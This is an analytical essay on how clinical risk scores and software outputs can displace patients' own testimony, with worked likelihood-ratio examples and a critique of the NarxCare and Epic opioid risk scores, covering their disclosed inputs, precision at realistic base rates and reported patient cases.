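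## By what steps can a tool's output displace what a patient says?

A woman comes to a clinic with a sore wrist and says that it is only sprained. Software marks a fracture on her X-ray, the doctor sees the line himself, and he puts the wrist in a cast, as he would have done whatever she had said. This is displacement of testimony, in which a tool's output takes the place of a patient's report, so that the report no longer affects the decision. The doctor has not wronged her, because the X-ray is far better evidence about the bone than her opinion. But suppose she had also said that two of her fingers were numb. An X-ray cannot show numbness, so if the doctor ignored that as well, the fracture label would have displaced a report it had no bearing on.

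One way to tell whether a tool has displaced a patient's report is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the patient had said something else. Whether it *should* have changed depends on how good each piece of evidence is. Displacement can happen in at least six ways, two of which begin before the patient arrives.

### What goes into the tool

The software may have no field for what the patient would say. Suppose a hospital monitors a woman with pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) using software that turns her oxygen level, heart rate and daily step count into a weekly risk score. She has begun sitting down to wash and no longer goes upstairs until bedtime, but by resting often she still manages the same number of steps. Her score stays the same, so the nurse, who works down a list sorted by score, does not ring her. No one asks her about these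 changes, so her account is left out without anyone having doubted her.

Armstrong and Winter (2026), in *The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, call this problem misrecognition. Digital systems represent patients mainly by what is easiest to measure, and the breathlessness and fatigue of pulmonary hypertension do not fit clinical categories well. Medicine preferred measurement before it had this software. Emah and Bennett (2025), in *Algorithmic emergence?*, write that evidence-based medicine in Britain has often led staff to rank measurable data above their own subjective knowledge too.

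Hospitals could include more of what patients know in the data their tools use. Researchers drew on interviews with patients to develop emPHasis-10, a short pulmonary hypertension questionnaire that covers topics such as energy, confidence and independence. Armstrong and Winter accept that expectations and placebo effects can distort such answers, and want doctors to use them alongside clinical measurements. Missing information also does less damage if staff remember that the tool lacks it. A nurse who phoned every patient once a month would hear about problems the tool doesn't record, such as trouble climbing stairs.

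Other tools take in the patient's account but give it almost no weight, because of the cases their developers trained them on. Each past case needs a label, the recorded answer that the software learns to reproduce. Suppose developers want to predict which women with severe pelvic pain have endometriosis. They label a case "yes" if a surgeon found the disease and "no" otherwise. But a woman whose doctor thought she was exaggerating never had surgery, so her label is "no" even if she was ill. If doctors were most sceptical of teenagers, the software will learn that severe pain in teenagers is rarely endometriosis. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because the test cases are mislabelled in the same way. When the next teenager describes her pain, her low score will look like independent evidence against her, although it partly reflects doctors' earlier scepticism of other teenagers.

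McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, list several ways psychiatric data can go wrong. Diagnoses may be unreliable, notes may contain stigmatizing descriptions, and some groups may appear in the data only when severely ill, because they struggled to get care earlier.

Sometimes the label is a poor proxy for what the developers wanted to predict. Armstrong and Winter cite a widely used algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used the cost of a patient's care to represent how ill she was. Black patients often had lower costs than White patients with similar needs, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. A Black patient who told her doctor that she was getting worse might then have a score that made her look fairly well because her care had cost little. This can happen even if no doctor disbelieved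 her.

### A risk score used as a lie detector

McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who needs opioids after surgery. Software in the prescription monitoring programme, the state database of controlled-drug prescriptions, rates her at high risk of opioid use disorder. She objects that she has taken opioids for endometriosis pain when necessary for over a decade without trouble, and that nothing else works. The physician knows that the software is widely used, concludes that she is an unreliable narrator, and refuses to prescribe.

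The software estimated her risk of a disorder, not whether she was telling the truth. To doubt her account because of the score, the physician had to assume that a patient at high risk already has the disorder, and that people who have it lie about their history. The score has become a marker of trustworthiness, a feature that a listener uses to judge whether to believe a speaker. Doubt of this kind spreads easily. The physician might also question how much pain she is in, or whether she is really allergic to another painkiller, though an opioid score has nothing to do with allergies. He has also ignored the ten years without trouble, which are direct evidence about the outcome the software was designed to predict, and which he could partly check in the same database.

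### How much is a denial worth?

The physician was entitled to give the score some weight. A calculation in odds shows how much, and what should happen to that weight when the patient replies. Odds compare the number of people who have an outcome with the number who do not. A likelihood ratio is how many times as common a piece of evidence is among people with the outcome as among people without it. To update the odds, one multiplies:

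odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the denial

Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients misuse their prescribed opioids, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 49. The tool is ten times as likely to flag a patient who misuses the drug as one who doesn't, which gives the flag a likelihood ratio of 10. A flagged patient then denies misuse, and her denial is credible because it is specific, explains the flag, and fits what the doctor can see. Suppose that denials this credible are only 0.3 times as common among patients who misuse the drug as among those who don't.

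| What the doctor takes into account | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the base rate | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| The flag | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| The flag and the credible denial | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| The flag, with the denial ignored | 10 to 49 | 17% |

The same calculation can be done with numbers of people. Out of 5,000 patients, 100 misuse the drug, and the tool flags 80 of them and 392 of the others. If 18 of the 80 and 294 of the 392 can credibly deny misuse, then 18 of those 312 people, or about 6%, are misusing the drug.

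A doctor who ignores the denial treats its likelihood ratio as 1 and is left with a probability of misuse nearly three times as high as the evidence supports. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) models testimonial injustice as the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility a hearer gives her. If reliability here means the probability that the denial is true given all the evidence, it is 94%, the doctor gives the denial 83%, and the gap is 11 percentage points. The size of the gap does not show whether prejudice caused it.

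The 17% already allows for a flagged patient being more likely to lie. If the doctor uses the flag once to raise the probability of misuse and again to dismiss the denial, he counts the same evidence twice. He reaches the same probability as if he had given the denial its full weight but treated the flag as having a ratio of 33 instead of 10. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, hold that testimonial injustice involving an algorithm requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility. Believing a tool too much and believing a patient too little are hard to tell apart because both can lead to the same probability. But "requires" seems too strong, since a doctor could rate the flag correctly at 10 and still not listen to the patient.

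A flag can sometimes justify giving a denial less weight without counting the same evidence twice. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that flagged patients are no better at giving credible denials than unflagged patients, both among those who misuse the drug and among those who do not. If the tool mainly flags people who have already talked several doctors into prescribing, they may be unusually persuasive, and the denial should count for less. The assumption can also fail in the patient's favour. Suppose the tool flagged her for having three prescribers, and she explains that all three work at the same practice. If the doctor checks and she is right, the flag becomes much weaker evidence of misuse, and the probability falls back to about 2% or lower.

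A likelihood ratio of 0.3 may also give the patient's denial too much weight. People who misuse opioids have reason to deny it. If 95% of them do, and so do 98% of everyone else, a denial has a ratio of 0.97 and lowers the probability of misuse only from 17% to 16.5%. A doctor is then right to give it almost no weight, even if the patient is honest and feels insulted. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* (2023) gives a similar example of a drug addict whom physicians rightly consider untrustworthy about events that matter to her care. That distrust should not extend to everything she says. Addiction may make her denial of drug use uninformative, but it is no reason to doubt her when she says she fell downstairs and hurt her ribs.

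Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, asks listeners to engage with what someone says before discounting it, at least when they have no reason to doubt her competence and she is an authority on the subject, as people usually are on their own feelings. This order also affects the odds, because a doctor cannot tell whether a denial is bare or credible until he asks what is behind it. If he stops at "I don't misuse them", he may give a weight of 0.97 to a denial that could have earned 0.3. He wrongs the patient if he discounts her word more than the evidence supports, which he can do just by failing to ask a follow-up question.

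### Deferring to the tool while believing the patient

In another of McCradden and colleagues' imagined cases, a patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department and asks for treatment for distressing suicidal thoughts. A model that predicts who needs urgent care gives a low score because the patient's record contains a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable moods and relationships. The model gives little weight to the patient's reasons for being at greater risk than usual. Staff refer the patient back to an outpatient clinic. McCradden and colleagues accept that an emergency department is sometimes the wrong place for such a patient, but say staff should examine the person before deciding this, rather than rely on the model's output alone.

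They call the case a testimonial injustice, but staff could act this way without doubting the patient. A nurse might believe every word but, with a full waiting room, not have time to overrule the software. Overriding the score also exposes her to more blame, because the mistake is hers alone if the patient turns out not to have needed a bed, whereas she can point to the score if she follows it and the patient comes to harm. McCradden and colleagues note that some clinicians may worry about liability if they go against an algorithm's recommendation, and that this pressure may grow if such tools become standard practice. In parts of the United States, physicians who fail to consult the prescription database can lose their licences.

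Byrnes and Spear (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare*, describe the patient's position as "two against one", because she must contend with a machine's authority as well as a clinician's. They also point out that hospitals adopt these systems to save time, and that staff who are short of time are unlikely to check the results. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, could make this worse. But a clinician who simply adopts the score adds no evidence of her own, so there is really only one opinion against the patient, even though she may feel outnumbered.

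A nurse may believe a patient and follow the software anyway, just as the resident who would not re-order Paul Kalanithi's drug may have believed him. The nurse has not misjudged her patient's credibility, but his words have made no difference to what she does, and training her to recognise her prejudices would not change that.

### Scores that patients cannot contest

Some clinics could use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and book a second person into the same slot. Suppose a man missed four appointments last spring because he was in another hospital with pneumonia. The software now rates him as unreliable, so he usually waits an hour and then gets a hurried consultation. He could explain the absences in one sentence, but he has no reason to because he doesn't know the score exists. Even if he did explain, the receptionist has no way to correct the score.

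Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that data-driven systems are especially likely to wrong people as knowers because people cannot see how the systems reach a result and have little means of getting a mistake corrected. Their main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a record as a model of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score on COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The company keeps the weights in its calculation secret, but by comparing his assessment with those of other inmates, Rodriguez worked out that the answer to one question had probably raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask the authorities to reassess it, but nothing changed.

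Symons and Alvarado see a hermeneutical injustice to Rodriguez, whom the system kept from understanding what had happened to him, and a harm to the supervisor, whom the authorities treated as less credible than the score. The letter clearly made no difference, so the score displaced it. But the officials may not have disbelieved the letter, since someone with no procedure for changing a score might have agreed with every word and filed it away. Rodriguez also seems to have lacked information more than concepts. He understood quite well what kind of mistake he was looking for, though Symons and Alvarado admit that nobody without access to the algorithm can tell whether he found the right question.

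Patients would find it harder to do what Rodriguez did. Milano and Prunkl (2024) argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that algorithmic profiling isolates people, which they call epistemic fragmentation, and that this isolation makes an injustice hard even to discover. Rodriguez lived among people who had the same kind of score and could compare his case with theirs. Patients in a waiting room rarely discuss their risk scores, and many will not know they have one.

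Symons and Alvarado's other main example is about an art historian with a job offer from a rival university. Her dean consults commercial software, which reports that her departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department insists that it would be a serious loss. Symons and Alvarado say that if the software's assessment is better than the head's, the head should defer to it and has suffered no epistemic harm. But such tools often rely on citations and recent articles, whereas art historians also value exhibition catalogues and older work. They suggest imagining that the dean instead consults a person who knows nothing about the field and arrives with a checklist and a calculator. The dean would obviously be wrong to prefer this consultant's total to the head's judgment, and the head could at least object to the checklist.

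The same substitution works in a clinic, with a stranger in place of the tool. The doctor leaves the room to consult the stranger, who has seen only the patient's pharmacy receipts and refuses to give reasons. Most people would not want the stranger's opinion to settle whether the patient is in pain. They might feel differently if the stranger had been right about 95 of the last 100 patients, which suggests that secrecy alone is not a good reason to ignore a tool. But if some of the receipts belonged to another patient with the same name, even an accurate stranger would not know, and the patient would need a chance to say so.

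Symons and Alvarado also claim that injustices of this kind are specific to data-driven technology, because no amount of education would make some of these systems intelligible. Their example supports this poorly, since they trace Rodriguez's problem to trade secrecy. A company can also keep a one-page checklist secret, and a law could require it to publish either the checklist or the data-driven system.

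### When the categories do not fit

A psychiatric patient hears her dead mother's voice most evenings. People in her church regard such visits as a gift, and she finds the voice comforting. Her clinic gives her an app that asks every week whether she has had hallucinations and how severe they were, from 0 to 10. If she answers truthfully, her psychiatrist sees a symptom becoming more frequent. If she answers "no", she hides something she would have been glad to talk about. The psychiatrist can believe all her answers and still not find out what the voice means to her, because the app gives her no way to report that a hallucination is welcome.

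*Spiritually significant hallucinations* (2024) describes this kind of problem as contributory injustice, in which a marginalized group has the concepts to make sense of an experience but the dominant group does not share them. This resembles the hermeneutical injustice of having one's concepts ignored. Russo, who has personal experience of psychiatric treatment, goes further in *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency* (2023) and argues that psychiatric diagnosis itself enables and reproduces testimonial injustice. If so, adding a comment box to the app would not be enough. It might still help a good deal in this case, because a psychiatrist can keep the diagnosis and learn that the voice does not need to go away.

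Clinicians can impose categories on a patient without any software. Bortolotti describes a recorded emergency assessment of Gemma, a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was barely eating. Gemma described the problem as outside her control, but the practitioner talked as if eating more were up to her and suggested that she have whatever she fancied. "It's not letting me," Gemma replied. The practitioner later proposed that someone sit with her at mealtimes, although she wanted specialist help. A patient filling in a form with only a box for "reduced appetite" would not get the chance to object, as Gemma did.

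Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, calls the automated version of this "automated hermeneutical appropriation". A system establishes what a term such as "addiction" means without human oversight, and doctors have little power to protect patients from the consequences. Pozzi developed the idea for the scores that American doctors see when they prescribe opioids, but it also applies to psychiatry. Developers who want to predict relapse have to define it. If they define it as admission to hospital, a man who got through a terrible month at home because his sister moved in would not count as having relapsed. "Without human oversight" is slightly misleading, since human developers chose the definition, but the problem remains that neither the man nor his doctor can challenge them.

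*First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) discusses tools that look for signs of mental illness in data from phones and wearable devices. In one study it describes, Henson and colleagues followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 without it for three to six months, and looked for days on which someone's movements, calls or sleep departed from their usual pattern. The method detected relapse with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. If 10% of patients were about to relapse, an alert would raise the probability to about 28%, and most alerts would be false. A phone left on a table can look like inactivity, and so can a broken leg. If the patient is on crutches, her injury explains the alert, and her psychiatrist should give it very little further weight.

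Slack and Barclay fear that he won't, partly because researchers describe such data as objective and self-reports as subjective, and psychiatric staff often treat disagreement as part of the illness. Treating her denial as a symptom gives it a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that it counts as evidence that she is ill. A bare denial can hardly justify that, because people who are well nearly always say so, and people who are relapsing cannot say it much more often. Some people lose awareness of their illness when they relapse, which brings the ratio closer to 1 but not much above it. The way she denies it could be evidence of relapse, for example if she says the phone company planted the data, but her psychiatrist would have to listen to her to find out.

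Patients may also come to trust the numbers over themselves. McCradden and colleagues think the suicidal patient with a low score might begin to question his own reliability. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, report a similar worry that therapeutic chatbots, by turning emotions into numbers, could detach people from their experience of those emotions. So far this is mostly a concern rather than an empirical finding, and only 11 of the 101 articles they reviewed used empirical methods.

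In McCradden and colleagues' last case, a patient has agreed to let an app scan his social media for signs that he is suicidal. After a day of bad news, he shares an article with the comment "brb, jumping off the balcony now". The app alerts his psychiatrist, who calls him in. He says he isn't suicidal, but the psychiatrist applies for a compulsory assessment anyway. McCradden and colleagues consider this a testimonial injustice. It may be, since the comment reads like a joke and the article would have helped to show that. But a psychiatrist can believe a patient and still act on an alert. A psychiatrist who thought he was 95% likely to be telling the truth might still decide that a 5% chance of suicide called for a compulsory assessment.

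The psychiatrist also has to consider that people who intend to kill themselves may deny it to stay out of hospital. Crichton and colleagues think physicians should accept what patients say about their own beliefs and desires unless there is good reason not to. They also observe that people familiar with psychiatric services become reluctant to disclose psychotic symptoms, because disclosure can lead to detention and treatment against their will. The same fear could lead people to conceal suicidal thoughts. If psychiatrists respond to truthful denials with compulsory assessments, more patients will learn to keep quiet, and denials will become even less informative to the next psychiatrist.

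## What happened when opioid patients were given risk scores?

In July 2020 a woman named Kathryn was in hospital with severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. She could usually control the pain with opioid tablets, and hospital staff also gave her opioids. They discharged her a couple of days later, although she was still unwell. A doctor told her that she was probably unaware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". She had not known that software was rating her. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her because of the scores, and pharmacies turned her away.

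In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) takes Kathryn's case from a *WIRED* article by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but her word carried less weight than the score. Pozzi argues that clinicians treat such scores as markers of trustworthiness, and that they need markers most when a patient's word is nearly all they have. An X-ray can support a patient's report of pain from a broken bone, but chronic pain often has no visible sign, so clinicians can easily come to rely on a number that appears objective.

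Pozzi objects that the scores are based on correlations across a population, and that a doctor cannot legitimately apply them to one patient without considering her circumstances. This seems a fair warning, but a statistic about similar patients is still some evidence about her.

As Pozzi tells it, the score clearly displaced Kathryn's testimony. It is less certain whether it also reduced her credibility. Her gynaecologist may have believed her but feared an investigation, since the authorities can act against doctors they think overprescribe.

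### What goes into the scores

Kathryn's scores came from NarxCare, software that Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health) supplies for use with prescription monitoring programmes. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes four scores, each running from 000 to 999. Three of them, the Narx Scores, compare the narcotics (mainly opioids), sedatives and stimulants that a patient has collected with those collected by other people in the state's database. The first two digits are a weighted average of rankings. Dose makes up half of the average, and the rest comes mainly from the number of prescribers and pharmacies and from overlapping prescriptions. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, so a narcotic score of 632 means an average of 63 and two active opioid prescriptions.

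Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at these scores early in the appointment, and notes that many health systems display them beside the patient's vital signs. A doctor may see the number before the patient has said anything. In one of the company's examples, a 46-year-old woman with anxiety has collected only benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, yet has a narcotic score of 30. The company designed the score this way to remind doctors that adding an opioid could be dangerous. But if she tells a new doctor that she has never taken opioids, her score will seem inconsistent with what she says, and he will have to read the prescriptions themselves to see that her records match her account.

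The fourth number is the Overdose Risk Score. Its developers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns several facts about a person into the odds of an outcome:

ln(odds of death) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Each x is a fact about the patient's prescriptions, such as the number of pharmacies she has used, and each b is a weight. The developers used data from one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. They chose the weights that best separated over 5,000 people who had died of unintentional overdoses from 500,000 people of similar age and sex who took prescribed controlled drugs and did not die. If the weight for pharmacies were 0.2, each extra pharmacy would multiply the patient's estimated odds of death by about 1.22. The increase would be the same whether she went there to hide a prescription or because her usual pharmacy had run out, since the formula has no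 term for her explanation.

The software converts the result into a three-digit number. According to Texas PMP's *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial for users of that state's database, the designers intended an increase of about 100 points to mean a doubled risk of death.

All nine inputs to the score come from prescription records. The total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight, at 25% to 30%. The others are the number of pharmacies, the number of prescribers (counted over two periods), opioid doses over longer periods, prescriptions for more than the equivalent of 120 milligrams of morphine a day, and two measures of sedative dose.

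### What critics thought the scores contained

Before Bamboo Health disclosed its overdose model in 2023, critics had assumed a much more intrusive one. In *Dosing Discrimination*, an influential 2022 law review article, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva listed a patient's criminal history, sexual trauma, number of prescribers, method of payment and distance travelled for treatment as inputs. Pozzi relied on this list and argued that using criminal history disadvantages racial minorities because the police watch them more closely. Of these five items, only the number of prescribers appears in the disclosed model.

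The critics had some basis for their other claims. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) told customers that the company's predictive scores combined prescription records with other information, which might include medical claims, health records, ambulance data and "criminal justice data". But Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that neither NarxCare nor any component has ever contained criminal history, medical claims or sexual assault history. Both could be true if the company once offered to add such data and no customer accepted. The answers begin with a remark about how easily misinformation spreads, which is a little unfair to people who believed the company's own advertising.

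Some of the old claims have persisted since the disclosure. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) still describes the criteria and their weights as unavailable to the public, and says that the software may in some cases use criminal records. The study is more useful as a history of how the opioid industry promoted the tool. In 2017, for example, the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma gave Virginia $3.1 million to connect NarxCare to health records.

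Without criminal history, Pozzi's argument about race loses its most direct support, but it could still be supported indirectly. Bamboo Health gives the example of a man with mild back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. The company points out that his clinic may have many doctors, or that he may depend on urgent care centres and emergency departments because he has trouble getting care elsewhere. If people who are poor or uninsured depend on such places more often, their scores will be higher for a reason unrelated to honesty. Data are needed to establish whether this happens and by how much. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, knew of no public analysis of how well the overdose score works for different groups of patients.

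The company has since changed the model. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) lists ten inputs for the overdose score, and the number of prescribers is no longer among them. The input with the most weight, 30%, is whether the patient has taken medication for opioid addiction. Being male counts for 16% and age for up to 6%. In one example, a 56-year-old man who has filled one testosterone prescription in the past year scores 320, which the company attributes to his age and sex. The company also says it matched the people who died with survivors of the same age and sex. The two groups could not then have differed in either characteristic, so it is unclear where those weights came from.

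Including addiction treatment in the score may be statistically justified, since people who have been addicted to opioids have a higher risk of overdose. But a woman who sought treatment and has been well for years still gets a higher score because she sought it. When she tells a new doctor that the treatment worked, she has to convince the doctor despite that score.

Published figures for how many states use NarxCare vary widely. McElfresh and colleagues give 44 of the 54 US monitoring programmes, and Kabella and colleagues give 52. Both numbers come from Bamboo Health's publicity. The company says in its FAQ that more than 20 states use NarxCare, and that more than 40 states and territories employ it to run their databases, not all of them with NarxCare. The higher figures probably include databases that the company runs without NarxCare. "More than 20" is the best available figure, though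 the software also reaches patients through five of the six major pharmacy chains.

### How often is a high score right?

In 2023 Bamboo Health reported that the overdose score had a precision of 75% and a sensitivity of 57%. Taken at face value, that precision means that three in four people with a high score die of an overdose. The share must be far lower among patients at an ordinary clinic, because so few of them will die this way.

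Suppose a tool did achieve those two figures in a population where 1% of patients have the outcome. Out of 100,000 patients, 1,000 have it. The tool flags 570 of them and 190 of the others, so its precision is 75%. If only 0.1% of patients have the outcome, the same tool flags 57 of the 100 who have it and about 192 of the others, and its precision falls to about 23%.

Bamboo Health also published a specificity of 81% for the real score, which means that it wrongly flags 19% of people without the outcome, compared with 0.19% for the imaginary tool. The table shows the precision at each error rate when sensitivity is 57%.

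| Patients who have the outcome | Precision if the tool wrongly flags 19% of the others | Precision if it wrongly flags 0.19% of the others |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75% | 99.7% |
| 11% | 27% | 97% |
| 1% | 3% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 23% |

At the published error rate, precision reaches 75% only if half the people in the sample have died. The company almost certainly calculated its figure on a sample like that. This is a legitimate way to compare two models, but a doctor who reads "precision: 75%" will assume it applies to her patients.

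The company counted 224 people in the training data who scored 800 or above, the top of the scale. Of these, 32 (about 14%) had died. More than half of all those who died had scored below 300.

Bamboo Health then tested the model on records from a second state, covering 2017 to 2023. It flagged 63% of the people who had died and 59% of those who had not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, so a score above the threshold should hardly have changed a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk. The company explains that illicit opioids, which do not appear in prescription databases, had become a much larger cause of death, and that more patients were taking medication for addiction, which the model counted towards their opioid dose. The newer model did better on data from the same period, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%. At a base rate of 1%, however, its precision would still be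 about 3%.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the older model from the company's description. They used millions of records from California's prescription database and more than a million from a national collection of insurance claims. They trained logistic regressions and several more complicated models, and added information about patients' neighbourhoods. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, far below the stated 0.75.

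The comparison has serious limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not have these patients' actual NarxCare scores and, most importantly, their models predicted outcomes other than overdose death. In the California data, the outcome was whether a patient would receive medication for opioid addiction. That depends on whether the patient seeks treatment and can get it, and the database misses much of the methadone that specialist clinics provide. In the insurance data, the outcome was a diagnosis of opioid-related harm. Those data did not show how many pharmacies a patient had used and included no one on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A model that predicts overdose deaths well might predict treatment or diagnoses badly.

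Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data. Most of the gap can be explained more simply by how rare the outcome was. About 1% of patients in the California data had it, and about 11% in the insurance data. At those base rates, Bamboo Health's own sensitivity and specificity give a precision of 3% and 27%, well within the range that Wang and colleagues found. The reconstruction therefore does not show that the company misreported its results, but it does show that a high score would mean little if doctors used it to find patients with outcomes this rare.

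### Epic's opioid score

Besides NarxCare, American doctors also see an opioid risk score from Epic, which makes one of the most widely used electronic health record systems. Epic introduced the score in 2019. According to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, nobody outside the company had evaluated it until Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) published *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*.

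The study followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. Within a year, 2,362 of them (0.3%) were diagnosed with it or had an opioid overdose. Epic's software had rated only 185 of these patients as high risk, a sensitivity of about 8%. It also gave a high-risk rating to about 2,480 patients who had neither outcome, so its precision was about 7%. Unlike the reconstruction of NarxCare, this study used the scores the software actually produced and the outcomes it was meant to predict.

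Still, about 81% of the time, a patient who went on to have the outcome had a higher score than one who did not. A high rating raised the probability of the outcome from 0.3% to 7%, so most flagged patients were false alarms.

Better software may do little to change this. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* tested a newer model for predicting opioid use disorder on patients of a Pittsburgh-based health system. The disorder developed in 2.5% of patients whose scores were in the top 10%. It developed in 8% of those in the top 1%, which was fourteen times the overall rate. In Northeastern Global News' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score*, the economist Angela Kilby, who has studied algorithms like NarxCare, compares the task to finding "a needle in a haystack."

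A precision of 7% is good enough for some purposes. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, does little harm to someone who never needs it, so a doctor could sensibly offer it to 100 flagged patients to reach 7. Refusing pain relief to the same 100 would be much harder to defend.

Low ratings can also replace a patient's testimony, as with the suicidal patient in McCradden and colleagues' example. Hooker and colleagues found that 2,177 of the 2,362 patients who had the outcome were in the low-risk group.

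### Did doctors turn patients away because of the scores?

Even if a risk score is a poor reason to distrust patients, doctors may never use it as one. Pozzi says that automated monitoring programmes considerably influence medical decisions, and she cites interviews with clinicians as evidence. She quotes a 2017 study by Leichtling and colleagues, in which clinicians who saw "worrisome PDMP [prescription drug monitoring programme] profiles" when they met new patients said they declined to prescribe unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify.

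However, a doctor can read a worrisome profile without any score, because the profile is a prescription history. Two other studies that Pozzi relies on, by Hildebran and colleagues, are also about how clinicians use the databases and discuss worrying data with patients. The first appeared in 2014, too early for the overdose score to have influenced it. The developers built that score from deaths in 2014 or later, according to the Texas tutorial, or between 2013 and 2016, according to the company. An early form of the Narx Scores existed by then, so some of the clinicians may have seen a score of some kind. Pozzi also cites research on callers to an Australian medicines helpline, but Bamboo Health says that all its NarxCare customers are in the United States.

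These studies are therefore good evidence that clinicians turn patients away after looking at prescription records, but only weak evidence about the effect of adding a score. A score might make matters worse, because a doctor who sees that a patient has had five prescribers can ask her why, whereas a doctor who sees only "671" doesn't know what to ask. But it might also help some patients, since a mid-range score could reassure a doctor whom a long list of opioid prescriptions would have alarmed.

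McElfresh and colleagues make the same inference as Pozzi but present it as one. They write that prescription data already lead some clinicians to refuse treatment or discharge patients, so "we should expect" some to use the overdose score in the same way. That expectation is reasonable. They also report that, as of 2023, nobody had evaluated the score's effect on patients or clinicians.

More than 40 states and territories use Bamboo Health's database, but only some have added NarxCare. Researchers could use this difference to test how the scores affect care, by following long-term opioid patients in states that turned the scores on and similar patients in states that had only the database. If sudden dose reductions became more common, and more patients lost their doctors, only where the scores appeared, the scores would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to find out whether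 those patients had been misusing their drugs, because stopping a prescription is sometimes the right decision.

Patients vary in how directly they blame the scores. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a 34-year-old woman named Amirault describes years of pain from sciatica, a degenerating disc and dying bone tissue. Doctors had refused her the opioid Percocet, but none had mentioned a score. She learned about NarxCare from a Facebook support group and became convinced that it had harmed her care. She may be right, but the refusal is weak evidence, because doctors have become more reluctant to prescribe opioids to anyone.

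A patient named Adams has stronger grounds for blaming the score. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* reports that her doctor told her he could not prescribe pain medicine because an algorithm had identified her as being at high risk of an overdose. Like Kathryn, she heard about the score from the person who made the decision. Even this does not prove that the score changed the outcome, since a doctor who has already decided to refuse may find it easier to blame software than to defend his own judgment. And if he meant what he said, he may have believed what she told him and still thought the drug might kill her.

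Lynn Webster, a pain specialist whose organisation petitioned the US regulator to remove NarxCare's overdose score from the market, thinks inflated scores may lead doctors to force patients off opioids or abandon them. He told Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, that this could increase the risk of overdose. More than twenty years ago, Webster designed a short questionnaire of his own to identify patients who needed closer monitoring while they took opioids. One question asked about sexual abuse before adolescence, and a "yes" added three points for women and none for men. A woman later told him that her doctor had refused her opioids because she had answered "yes". The doctor seems to have believed her, and she lost the treatment by answering honestly. A revised questionnaire has dropped the question.

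### The maker's reply

Bamboo Health says that NarxCare does not stigmatise patients and that doctors make the decisions. It repeats throughout its documents that nobody should use the scores as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing medication. A patient who thinks a doctor has wrongly refused her medication can talk to the doctor, or contact the state's database administrator or medical board. If the records contain a mistake, she can ask the state to correct it.

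The warning about sole justification is sensible but leaves doctors a lot of discretion. A doctor can follow it and still refuse a patient because of a high score and a vague sense of unease, even if nothing the patient said affected the decision. Kabella and colleagues recount that at a trial in 2021, a senior pharmacy director worried that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score. Correcting the records would not help a patient like the man with 17 prescribers, because his records are accurate. He needs someone to listen to why he saw so many.

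The company also says that the overdose score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. This claim has some basis, because the developers chose how many survivors to compare with the people who died. Their data can therefore show that a pattern of prescriptions is more common among the dead, but not how likely any patient is to die. Yet in 2023 the company called the score an indicator "of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", and in late 2024 the standard screen still labelled it "Overdose Risk Score". A busy doctor is likely to read those words as a prediction.

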